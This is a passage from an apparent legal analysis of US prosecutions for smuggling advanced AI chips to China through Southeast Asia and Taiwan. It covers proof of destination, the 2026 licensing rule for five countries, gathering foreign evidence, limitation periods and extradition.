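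This is strong evidence that the invoice was false, since few businesses sell $28.4 million of equipment to a customer that nobody can find. The defense could say that the customer had moved or closed before the officer visited, or that it had deceived ALX as well. But even if the jury rejects those explanations, a missing customer in Singapore does not prove that any chips went to China. They might have gone to another buyer in Singapore who was hiding from the tax authorities, or to a third country where exports needed no license. In either case, an exporter who lied about the customer would have broken the law on export documents, but would not have exported chips to China without a license.

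The other evidence narrows the possibilities, as the table shows.

| Evidence in the ALX case | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore customer that a US officer could not find | The invoice named a false customer | Who the real customer was |
| Freight forwarders as the recipients | The recipients were not going to use the chips | Where they sent them |
| No payment from the named recipients | Somebody else was the buyer | Who, and in which country |
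| Payments from Hong Kong and China | The buyers were Chinese | Whether the chips went to China or to a site elsewhere |
| A false label on the December 2024 shipment | Somebody wanted to hide the contents | The destination |
| Phone messages about shipping chips to China through Malaysia | The plan, and knowledge that it was illegal | Which shipments the messages concern |

An honest exporter might use a forwarder and have a third party pay the bill once, but it is hard to believe that one would do so for 21 shipments. Prosecutors also point out that ALX was founded shortly after the license requirement began, but this is weaker evidence because a lawful business might have opened then for other reasons.

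The $1 million payment from China in January 2024 may help prosecutors in another way, because it came two months after the license requirement for buyers headquartered in China took effect. If the company that paid was the real buyer of a later shipment, ALX needed a license even if the chips stayed in Malaysia. Prosecutors would have to show that the chips were for that company, and that it was not lending money to somebody else.

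The phone messages are the most valuable evidence because they bear on both the chips' destination and the defendants' knowledge. Agents found them on phones seized from the ALX office a few days before the arrests. Without the phones, the jury would have to infer the destination mostly from the money.

It is not clear how the case ended. The last step mentioned in the Justice Department's announcement is an arraignment set for September 11, 2025. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling excluding key evidence across five chip prosecutions. One of the five was in Los Angeles, but the article did not name the defendants, and its description would fit either ALX or Earthmade Computer. The case is therefore better evidence of how prosecutors use a false declaration to argue that chips were bound for China than of whether that argument works.

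### Payments, messages and shipments that never left

A payment from China helps prosecutors most when it matches a particular shipment. If a Shenzhen company wires the exact amount on an invoice two days before the crate leaves, the defense has to explain the coincidence. But when money arrives in round sums over a year, the defense can say it was for something else, such as graphics cards that needed no license.

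Messages from the buyer can be better evidence than messages from the seller. A seller may prefer not to discuss where the goods are going, but a buyer who has paid several million dollars wants to know when they will reach his warehouse and who will clear them through customs in Hong Kong. The buyer is usually abroad and will not testify, so the defense will object that his messages are hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered to prove that what they assert is true. The federal rules of evidence allow a conspirator's statements as evidence against the other members if he made them during the conspiracy and to advance it. A message arranging delivery should qualify, but one boasting to a friend about the deal may not. Under *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the judge decides whether it is more likely than not that the conspiracy existed and that the buyer and the defendant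 both belonged to it.

When agents seize a crate of chips at the airport, they can easily show what is in it. But the crate never reaches Malaysia, so prosecutors have to prove that it would have gone on from there to China. Earlier shipments can help them do so. In the Tampa case, agents stopped two planned exports after the defendants had completed two others. If the jury accepts that the first two went to China, it will more readily believe that the next two were going there.

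Prosecutors can convict someone of attempt or conspiracy without proving that an export was completed. For an attempt, they must prove that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it, such as delivering a falsely labeled crate to an airline. For a conspiracy, they must prove that there was an agreement to break the law and that the defendant knowingly joined it. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers in the Zheng case failed its checks and received no GPUs from it, but that does not defeat the conspiracy charge.

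Prosecutors bringing these charges must still prove the destination. A defendant who agreed to send servers to Bangkok conspired to export them to China only if he also agreed that they would be sent on there.

Agents therefore have a difficult choice when they find a suspicious crate. If they seize it, they keep the chips out of China but can't see who would have collected it in Kuala Lumpur. If they let it go and track it, they may get much better evidence, or they may lose the chips.

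### Earthmade Computer

The indictment of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, relies on several of these kinds of evidence. Agents arrested him on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others bought restricted servers and sent more than $300 million worth of them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permissible end users. Kovar reports that he is charged with conspiracy to violate the export laws, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Because the export charge is for conspiracy, the jury could convict him on it without tracing every server to China.

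Two Malaysian shipping companies made payments of more than $176 million between January and October 2024. The payments suggest that the companies were acting for somebody else, because a shipping company normally receives money for moving goods and does not pay the seller for them. They do not by themselves indicate that the chips were bound for China. The defense could also answer that logistics firms sometimes buy equipment for a client and bill the client later. To identify the client, prosecutors would want to see who paid the shipping companies, and they would normally need the Malaysian government's help to get bank records in Malaysia.

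One transaction has a more direct link to China. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

It may be difficult to get that statement before a jury. Prosecutors could argue that the co-conspirator was advancing the conspiracy if he was trying to keep the scheme going, for instance by persuading the official to let more goods through, but not if he was confessing. The Sixth Amendment, under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), also generally bars prosecutors from using a statement that a person made to help an investigation unless the defendant has had a chance to question that person. The simplest solution is for the co-conspirator to testify in Los Angeles, if prosecutors can get him there.

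Even if the jury hears and believes the statement, it would show only where 27 servers went, not what Lui expected when he shipped them. Those servers were worth about one-fortieth of the alleged total. Prosecutors will have to persuade the jury that the other orders followed the same pattern and that Lui knew it. Evidence that the orders shared shipping companies or false end users would help.

The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) quotes Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, as alleging that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. This goes further than the alleged facts about the 27 servers. ECRA does not require proof of a link to the Chinese government, and prosecutors would be unwise to promise it to a jury without good evidence, because the defense could use a failure to prove it to cast doubt on the rest of the case.

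### When an inspection misleads

The US officer's visit in Singapore counted against ALX because he could not find the customer. But an inspection that finds everything in order might not settle the matter for the defense, as the Super Micro case shows. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at nonworking units and that the real servers had already gone to China.

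The count would have been useful evidence for the defense if nobody had discovered this, because it came from the manufacturer's own compliance team. But according to EconoTimes, the indictment also says that one auditor was away, lodging with a buyer in Southeast Asia, which would give prosecutors a reason to question the count. A prosecutor who finds a reassuring inspection report should therefore ask what the inspectors did. They may have counted boxes, compared serial numbers with a list, or switched the machines on. Only a working machine is good evidence that the chips were there, and only on that day.

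Citing the episode, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, check the labels for tampering, and confirm the identity of the people who show them around. They still rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but note that inspectors need a reliable record of which chips should be at the site.

If prosecutors can prove that the defendants staged the inspection, the staging is evidence against them. People have little reason to set out dummy servers when the real ones are still in the building, so the dummies suggest that the real servers had gone and that somebody wanted to hide this from the inspectors. But the dummies do not show where the real servers went. A buyer who had resold them to a data center in Indonesia might also have wanted to hide that from the manufacturer. To prove that the servers were bound for China, prosecutors still need shipping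 records, messages or a witness such as Willy Sun, the broker who has agreed to testify if they ask him.

### The license requirement for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has removed much of this difficulty for new shipments. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion," and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. BIS filed the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later.

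An unlicensed shipment to Malaysia can now be a violation wherever the chips go afterwards. Prosecutors can prove it with the export filing, the airline's records and a search of BIS's license files, all of which they can usually get in the United States. If ALX had sent its December 2024 shipment two years later, prosecutors could have charged it as an unlicensed export to Southeast Asia without mentioning China.

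Prosecutors would still have to prove willfulness. An exporter can no longer defend himself by claiming he thought the chips would stay in Malaysia, but he can claim he did not know that exports to Malaysia now needed a license. For the first few months this may be believable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention any of the five countries. Someone who read only the press release would learn about limits on remote computing but nothing about shipments to Malaysia. The excuse will weaken as manufacturers and forwarders start asking customers for license numbers, and false paperwork would undermine it from the start.

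Smugglers may also try to use an exclusion in the rule. The new requirement does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. A smuggler could claim that the customer in Singapore belongs to an American company. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the claim was false and that he knew it, much as they do when a smuggler names a false end user. But they would have his report to the government, which would contain a specific claim they could check. Someone who gets a license by inventing a customer leaves a similar record in the application.

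Prosecutors will probably still want to prove, when they can, that the chips were going to China. A jury may regard an unlicensed sale to a real Malaysian university as a paperwork mistake, and a judge may give a light sentence for it. Proof that the chips were going to China also remains essential when they are shipped through a country that needs no license. If a smuggler moves his business from Malaysia to Japan, for example, prosecutors would again have to prove where the chips were really going.

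The cases already in court still fall under the earlier rules. Defense lawyers may even cite the new requirement as confirmation that most exports to Malaysia were already lawful. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule gives qualifying goods already in transit a conditional 30-day grace period, so prosecutors should check the exact dates of anything that arrived before late December 2026.

Under another part of the rule, exporters now need a license if they know that the chips are for a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. An exporter can therefore violate the rule even if the chips never leave Malaysia, and the best evidence may be the data center's contracts and usage records.

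### Location records

In the ALX and Earthmade cases, investigators reconstructed the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years later. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chips themselves reported nothing about where they were. Chips can report their location, and those records could become evidence, though they would prove less than one might expect.

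The simplest way to locate chips is with software that the operator installs to report on them, but an operator who is hiding something can switch it off. A more reliable method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signed message from a server at a known place. A signal in optical fiber takes about one millisecond to travel 100 kilometers and back, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,600 kilometers away.

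A slow reply is much harder to interpret. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds might come from Shenzhen, or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested network. Timing records are therefore more useful for clearing an exporter than for convicting one, unless there is a trusted server close to where the chip is. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip package to make the timing more precise, but have tested this only in simulation. Avellar and Grunewald add that timing checks show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler would move them.

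The strongest record would be a fast reply to a server in Hong Kong from a chip whose serial number appears on the defendant's invoice. If an engineer explained the record, a jury could accept that the chip had reached China. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the defendant planned for it to go there when he shipped it. A single reply a year after the sale would not help much to prove his plan, but replies from chips in several shipments, each within days of delivery to Malaysia, would make an innocent resale hard to believe.

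## Getting evidence from transit countries

In the Earthmade case, Malaysian banks probably hold the records that would show whose money the shipping companies were sending. The warehouse logs, the export papers for the second leg of the journey and most of the people who handled the crates are probably in Malaysia too. American agents have no power to search a warehouse there, and a Malaysian company can ignore an American subpoena.

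Prosecutors therefore need help from the transit country or copies of the same records held in the United States. They have five main ways to get this evidence. The delays below are rough because they vary with the country and how precise the request is.

| Route | Typical delay | What it yields | Use at a US trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | Days or weeks once the host agrees | Whether the goods are there, and any papers the company chooses to show | The US official can testify about what he saw |
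| Informal police or customs help | Days to months | Leads, company details, shipping data | Little, unless a witness or a formal request follows |
| Mutual legal assistance request | Several months to two years or more | Bank records, searches, witness interviews | Good, if the records arrive with the right certificate |
| Letters rogatory | A year or more | Documents or testimony that a foreign court agrees to order | Good, on the same condition |
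| Order to a company within US reach | Days or weeks, longer if the company objects | Emails, sales files, records of dollar payments | Good |

### From an inspection to a court order

US officials can carry out an end-use check only if the host government allows it. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that after BIS announced the license requirement for five countries in November 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government could facilitate American checks on companies there. But the visiting officer cannot make a company open a locked room or hand over its accounts. BIS can also apply pressure through a policy it adopted in October 2022. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS may put the company on a list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 days on the Entity List, which makes American goods much harder to buy.

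A check also reveals American interest in a company. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore's police had been investigating the data center company Megaspeed for four months when they first learned of American interest in it, through a BIS inspection in June 2025.

Informal help is often the next step. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations have officers at embassies who can ask local police whether a company exists or ask customs whether a crate has left the country. This requires no court order, so the answer may come quickly. If a Malaysian customs officer emails that a crate went on to Shenzhen, an American agent can cite the email in an affidavit for a search warrant, because such affidavits may contain hearsay. A jury would normally not see the email, but prosecutors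 can use it to learn which airline and date to name in a formal request.

Prosecutors usually make a formal request for foreign evidence through mutual legal assistance, the channel by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. The prosecutor drafts the request and sends it to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which passes it to its counterpart abroad. A local prosecutor there may then need a court order. Officials can send the request back at any stage if it is too vague. A request for "all records" of a Malaysian shipping company is likely to fail, whereas a request for one account between January and October 2024 has a much better chance. In 2013 a White House review group found that requests coming into the United States took about ten months on average. How long outgoing requests take depends on how busy and how willing the foreign office is.

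Many countries also require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime under their own law. If a prosecutor describes the case only as an unlicensed export to China, a country that doesn't restrict such exports may provide no evidence. The request has a better chance if it also describes forged invoices and lies to a supplier, because nearly every country punishes those.

Where no treaty applies, an American court can send letters rogatory, a request to a foreign court, usually sent through diplomats. The foreign court has no duty to comply. Prosecutors should expect the process to take a year or more, according to the Justice Department's manual for them. Defendants generally have to use this route even where a treaty exists, because assistance treaties are for governments to use. A defendant who says his Malaysian customer installed the servers may therefore find it harder than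 the prosecution to get the customer's records.

Prosecutors should usually begin with companies they can reach from the United States. The seller's files and many email accounts are there, and payments in dollars usually pass through American banks. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. WhatsApp cannot produce the text of encrypted messages, so agents still need to get them from a user's phone. The government can also subpoena a foreign bank that keeps an account at an American bank, and since 2021 it has been able to demand records of any account at the foreign bank. The D.C. Circuit upheld contempt findings against three Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation of North Korean finance (*In re Sealed Case*, 2019).

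A subpoena of this kind could show who funded the Malaysian shipping companies in the Earthmade case. It could also require a bank to break Malaysian secrecy law, and Malaysian officials might be slower to help in later cases. Prosecutors need approval from the Office of International Affairs to use one.

### Getting foreign records and witnesses before a jury

A bank statement from Kuala Lumpur is hearsay if prosecutors offer it to prove that a payment took place. Section 3505 of the federal criminal code makes an exception for most foreign business records. Someone at the bank must sign a certificate saying that the bank made the record at about the time of the payment, from information supplied by a person who knew of it, and that the bank regularly makes and keeps such records. Signing a false certificate must be punishable as a crime in the signer's country. Prosecutors have to give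 the defense notice, and the judge can still exclude a record that looks untrustworthy.

Ordinary business records rarely fall under the *Crawford* rule on statements to investigators, because people make them to run a business, not to prove a crime. In *United States v. Anekwu* (2012), the Ninth Circuit found no plain error in the use of certificates to authenticate foreign records. But a Malaysian police officer writes a report for an investigation, so to use it, prosecutors normally need the officer to testify.

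Section 3505 works well for banks, airlines and large freight forwarders, but badly for front companies and smugglers. If a front company has closed, nobody is left to sign the certification, and a smuggler who is still in business does not want to sign it. Prosecutors can often put such a company's false invoices in evidence anyway, because they are offering the invoices to show that the company lied, rather than to prove what the invoices state. But they still have to show that the invoices are genuine copies of what the company sent.

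An American court can summon a US citizen or resident from abroad, but it cannot compel a Malaysian warehouse manager to testify in the United States. If he will not travel, prosecutors can ask for a deposition under Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in which lawyers for both sides question him under oath, usually on video. The court can allow a deposition in exceptional circumstances and when justice requires it, but the foreign government also has to permit it.

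The defendant normally has a right to attend a deposition. If it is held abroad and he cannot attend, for instance because nobody can guarantee his custody on the journey, the judge must make specific findings before it can go ahead. These findings include that the testimony could provide substantial proof of a material fact, that the witness is unlikely to come to the trial, and that the defendant can take part meaningfully, for example through a video link and a private line to his lawyer.

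Under *Crawford*, prosecutors can play a recorded deposition for the jury only if they show that the defense had a chance to cross-examine the witness and that the witness is unavailable for trial. In *United States v. Burden* (D.C. Circuit, 2019), a case about gun parts exported to Thailand, a Thai man who had pleaded guilty gave a videotaped deposition, and defense lawyers questioned him. The government then deported him and played the video at the trial. It had met the first condition but not the second.

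The D.C. Circuit vacated the convictions. It held that the government must make reasonable, good-faith efforts to bring a witness to trial, and that this duty applies before it deports him. Prosecutors could have given the witness a subpoena, offered to pay for his return, or asked him to promise to come back. Trying to contact him in Thailand after deporting him was not enough.

*Burden* matters for chip cases because so many potential witnesses are foreigners who will face deportation after serving a sentence. Prosecutors in the Manhattan case over Super Micro servers have so far avoided this problem with Willy Sun, the broker who pleaded guilty. EconoTimes reports that he is under home detention in New York and that his co-defendant Wally Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027, four months before Sun's sentencing. If Liaw's trial is delayed past Sun's sentencing, prosecutors will have to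 consider how to keep Sun in the country.

### The limitation period

Waiting for a foreign bank's records can also use up the time for bringing charges. ECRA sets no limit, so the general federal limit of five years applies. In April 2024 Congress raised the limit for violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act from five years to ten. That change did not cover ECRA, although a prosecutor close to the limit would need to check for later amendments. For a shipment made just after the chip controls began, the five years end in the fall of 2027. For a conspiracy, the five years generally start with the last act that advanced the conspiracy.

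Section 3292 of the criminal code lets a court suspend the statute of limitations while a request for foreign evidence is pending. The government must have made an official request, which can be a treaty request, letters rogatory or another request between law enforcement authorities. It must also show that the evidence is probably in the foreign country, or reasonably appeared to be when it made the request. It has to apply for the suspension before the grand jury returns an indictment, and in *United States v. Kozeny* (2008) the Second Circuit held that it must also apply before the original limitations period expires.

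The pause starts on the day of the request and ends when the foreign authority takes its final action. It can last up to three years in total. But if every answer arrives before the original deadline, the government gains at most six months.

Suppose a reseller shipped H100s on March 1, 2024, so the ordinary deadline is March 1, 2029. Prosecutors send Malaysia a request on September 1, 2027. If Malaysia gives its final answer a year later, the new deadline is September 1, 2029. If Malaysia never answers, the deadline moves to March 1, 2032. Prosecutors therefore have reason to send a request early, even to a slow country. But a three-year delay can still damage a case, since banks discard old records and witnesses move away.

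### Six transit points compared

Prosecutors have very different prospects in the places through which chips have passed.

| Place | Assistance arrangement with the United States | Does local law make diversion a crime? | Action on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No general treaty; it can help under its own statute | Not as a breach of US controls, but lying about the end user can be fraud | Charged five people and six companies |
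| Malaysia | Treaty in force since 2009 | Since July 2025, moving US-origin AI chips out of or through the country requires a permit | Introduced the permit |
| Thailand | Treaty in force since 1993 | Its 2019 trade control law aims at weapons of mass destruction; fraud and customs laws may apply | Little in public |
| Taiwan | Agreement of 2002 between the two sides' unofficial offices | Forged papers and betrayal of an employer are crimes; the export itself may not be | Indicted nine people |
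| United Arab Emirates | Treaty signed in 2022, subject to ratification | Its 2021 control law covers goods on its own list | Promised in a 2025 agreement with Washington to guard against diversion |
| Hong Kong | Agreement suspended since August 2020 | It licenses goods on its own list and does not enforce US controls | No known help to US prosecutors |

On paper, Malaysia is now the best of the six for an American prosecutor. Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment* reported in March 2025 that the Malaysian trade ministry was still determining whether anyone had broken Malaysian law in the shipments from Singapore, and that the ministry said it honored rules agreed multilaterally. Four months later, Malaysia introduced the permit. For later shipments, American prosecutors can cite a Malaysian offense that closely resembles the American one. Most of the shipments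 in the ALX and Earthmade cases came earlier, so prosecutors in those cases would have to rely on fraud, forgery or false customs declarations to show dual criminality.

Singapore has capable courts and police, but it may not have the evidence. Tham reports 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Most went straight from the factory to another country without entering Singapore. A Singapore bank may know who paid for them, but Singapore's customs officers could tell a jury little about where they went.

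Hong Kong is the hardest transit point to get evidence from. It suspended its legal assistance agreement with the United States after Washington ended their extradition agreement in 2020, and US export rules treat chips that arrive there as having already reached China. Prosecutors who need to know what happened in Hong Kong have to rely on evidence from phones, cooperating witnesses and banks that hold accounts in the United States.

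### Why a country that ignores US controls may still prosecute

Singapore's government has said repeatedly that it does not enforce other countries' export controls. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the home affairs minister explained that it could still prosecute for fraud, which means making a false statement to get somebody to do what they would not otherwise have done. If a buyer falsely tells Dell that he will keep the servers, and Dell sells them because it believes him, he may have committed fraud in Singapore regardless of American restrictions on exports to China.

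The American controls still matter to such a case because they explain why Dell asked. But the Singapore court has to decide whether the defendant lied and did so dishonestly, not whether a chip needed a license or whether he knew about the licensing rules. Forgery works in a similar way, since whether a customs paper is false does not depend on where the crate ends up.

This makes the local case easier to prove than an American one, and politically easier to bring. A government can say that it is protecting its own reputation and businesses rather than helping one great power against another. But local investigators may finish their case without finding out where the chips went, which is a drawback for American prosecutors.

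### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, not a U.S. request. Police carried out raids on February 26, 2025, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, executives of the Aperia group of companies, and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a firm called Luxuriate Your Life. The servers came from Dell and Super Micro and went on to Malaysia. A few days later, the minister said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

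The case has since grown considerably. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that prosecutors accuse Wei, Woon and Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, of conspiring to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The alleged lies run from November 2023 to February 2025. Li allegedly told Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the firm would keep and lease out the servers. Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026 and four companies that July, and police barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, adds that Wei, who now faces 11 charges, allegedly spent more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house.

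On November 13, 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), two companies in which he was an officer acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and he faces one charge for each. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that the charges are for money laundering. Prosecutors treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

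That theory reaches people further down the chain than American law easily can. Police say that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from a crime, which is a much lower standard than the knowledge of illegality that ECRA requires. A middleman who asked no questions might escape conviction in Los Angeles but still risk it in Singapore. Singapore's prosecutors will still have to prove the underlying fraud, though, which requires showing what the suppliers were told and believed.

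No court has yet tested the evidence at trial. The first four defendants had entered no pleas by July 1, 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026), and no verdict was public by early December. The charges described in the press do not require proof that any server reached China.

### The Keelung indictment

On August 24, 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that customs officers intercepted the other 56 before they left Taiwan, after they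 had been declared as bound for Japan.

Prosecutors say that a company called Feihu placed the order and that the paperwork listed a Taiwanese data center as the servers' location. The defendants allegedly knew that the data center had too little power and bandwidth for 130 servers. A manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, surnamed Chang, emailed his superiors that he had completed the required checks, and allegedly hid that the money came from a Chinese company. The Central News Agency report *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) puts the profit at about $21.2 million. A Super Micro sales manager allegedly worked out that a colleague's orders were going to China and received a share of the profit for keeping quiet.

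Eight of the nine defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth faces separate charges over money taken from a distributor. Breach of trust is a crime against an employer or client, so on this charge the victims include the companies whose own staff approved the order. The Taiwanese report *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* (何, 2026) states that exporting the servers to China was not directly illegal in Taiwan. This fits the charges but may be too broad, because Taiwan requires permits for some strategic goods.

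Prosecutors are seeking the maximum of five years in prison for Chang and three others, and leniency for two men who confessed and cooperated. No verdict was public by early December 2026, and police were still looking for the head of one company, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026).

The evidence about power and bandwidth would be just as useful in an American court, because it suggests that the people who arranged the sale knew from the start that the servers would not stay in Taiwan.

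### Do local prosecutions help an American case?

Local investigators can conduct searches that American agents cannot. *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Keelung prosecutors had Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters near Taipei searched, along with two other companies. Steven Chang, the Manhattan defendant who remains at large in Taiwan, was formerly Super Micro's general manager there. The public record does not connect him to the Keelung case, but if the searchers took files from his time at the company, American prosecutors could ask for them under the 2002 agreement.

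Such files would be easier to use than confessions. The two men who confessed in Taiwan could be valuable witnesses in an American trial, but only if they came to testify or gave a deposition. Their statements to Taiwanese prosecutors would not normally be admissible against anyone else.

A foreign investigation can also make evidence unusable. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), the Second Circuit held that American prosecutors cannot use testimony that a foreign government compelled from a defendant. British regulators had lawfully forced two London bankers to answer questions. A witness read their answers before he testified in New York, and the court reversed the bankers' convictions and dismissed the indictment. Prosecutors in Manhattan, which is in the Second Circuit, should therefore find out how a foreign agency obtained a statement before anyone on their team or any witness reads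 it.

A local prosecution can also delay or prevent an American one. A local court may keep original documents until the last appeal is over, and assistance treaties usually let a country postpone help that would interfere with its own case. The accused may be in a local prison or have surrendered their passports. American law allows the United States to prosecute someone for conduct already tried abroad, but a foreign government may refuse to extradite somebody it has already tried. A defendant could then serve only a five-year sentence in Taiwan for conduct that carries up to 20 years under ECRA.

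Singapore's complaint so far is that it has received too little help from the United States. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that police needed information from Supermicro, received limited cooperation, and raised the matter with American officials in July 2025. It says that since that September police have repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help and have received little. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, reports that the FBI did not answer questions about this and that the Justice Department only pointed to its announcement of the Manhattan arrests. In its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), by contrast, Supermicro says it is cooperating with the authorities in Taiwan and is not a target of their investigation.

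The US government has not explained the difference. It may have wanted to protect the Manhattan case, since sharing evidence before a trial can reveal what prosecutors know, and American law restricts disclosure of grand jury material. Singapore could also file a formal request, and an American judge could then order a company to produce records. Singapore's public statements do not make clear whether it has filed one.

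During the delay, Megaspeed's former chief executive was able to leave Singapore, which extradites people to the United States. Police there had held her passport for eight months, but in February 2026 they decided they had too little evidence to charge her over the suspected false declarations, and returned it. She left the same day. Better records from Super Micro might not have changed the police's decision, and nobody has said that American prosecutors wanted to charge her.

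In April 2026, three weeks after the Manhattan indictment became public, the minister told parliament that the United States, for its part, had not approached Singapore with information about any Singaporean involvement, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). Police forces often share evidence in secret, so they may have exchanged more than the public record shows. However, there is no public sign that evidence from the Singapore or Keelung files has reached an American jury.

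Prosecutions in transit countries probably do more to stop shipments than to help convict anyone in the United States. Taiwan kept 56 servers from leaving, and Singapore has stopped a large reseller from operating, at least for now. To benefit from a foreign investigation, an American prosecutor should send a formal request for evidence as soon as the investigation becomes public, and agree early with the other country on who will charge whom.

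Singapore and the US are now trying to improve the arrangement. *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that they want "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement." If that means more inspections, it will help BIS decide which companies deserve a license. But to convict someone for a past shipment, prosecutors need certified bank and freight records, which an inspector has no power to demand.

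## Reaching defendants in China and elsewhere abroad

If bank records from Kuala Lumpur identified the buyer in Shenzhen who paid for a crate of H100s, and a broker were willing to name him in court, a grand jury would probably indict him. But if he stayed in China, he would almost certainly never stand trial, because China will not send him to the United States and an American court cannot begin a trial without him.

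### No extradition and no trial in absence

The United States and China have no extradition treaty. China can extradite people without one, but Article 8 of the National People's Congress' *Extradition Law of the People's Republic of China* (2000) requires officials to reject any request for a Chinese national, according to the English text published by UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office. A Canadian broker living in Shanghai wouldn't have that protection. But Article 3 in the same text rules out any extradition that would impair China's sovereignty, security or public interests, and Chinese officials could easily claim that extraditing someone for violating American chip controls would do so.

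Hong Kong signed an extradition agreement with the United States in 1996. Washington suspended it in August 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. Even before then, Hong Kong could refuse to surrender Chinese nationals in cases that touched on China's defense, foreign affairs or essential public interests.

American federal courts cannot try the buyer in his absence, as some countries would, because Rule 43 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires the defendant to be present when the trial begins. In *Crosby v. United States* (1993), a man charged with mail fraud in Minnesota attended the early hearings and then disappeared before trial. The judge held the trial without him, and the jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Rule 43 does not allow a trial to begin without the defendant, even if he ran away on purpose.

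The rule has an exception for a defendant who is present when the trial starts and then leaves voluntarily. The Fifth Circuit, like several other appeals courts, treats jury selection as the start. A smuggler on bail can therefore block his trial by flying to Shanghai before jury selection, but if he leaves afterwards, he can be convicted in his absence.

If prosecutors indict a defendant within the five-year limit, the indictment does not expire while he stays abroad. They could try the Shenzhen buyer 15 years later if he came to New York and they still had witnesses who remembered the shipments.

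### Dual criminality

Where a treaty exists, it usually applies the dual criminality test to extradition also, and often requires that both countries can punish the crime with more than a year in prison. The foreign judge looks at what the defendant did, so the two countries can have different names for the offense. An unlicensed chip export may fail the test because few other countries restrict that trade.

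Lim Yong Nam, a Singaporean, benefited from this rule for a while. American prosecutors accused him of helping to buy 6,000 radio modules from a Minnesota company, which was told they were for Singapore, and of sending them on to Iran. Coalition forces later found some of them in roadside bombs in Iraq. In 2012 Singapore's High Court refused to extradite him because his alleged conduct was not an extraditable crime under Singapore law. It allowed the extradition of two other men over military antennas. In 2014 Lim went to Indonesia, where police detained him at the United States' request. Indonesia surrendered him in 2016, and a judge in Washington sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

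Lim's case was much like the ones in Los Angeles, except that it involved radio modules instead of chips. A prosecutor seeking a chip smuggler's extradition should therefore describe the forged papers and the lies to suppliers as well as the export, just as in a request for evidence.

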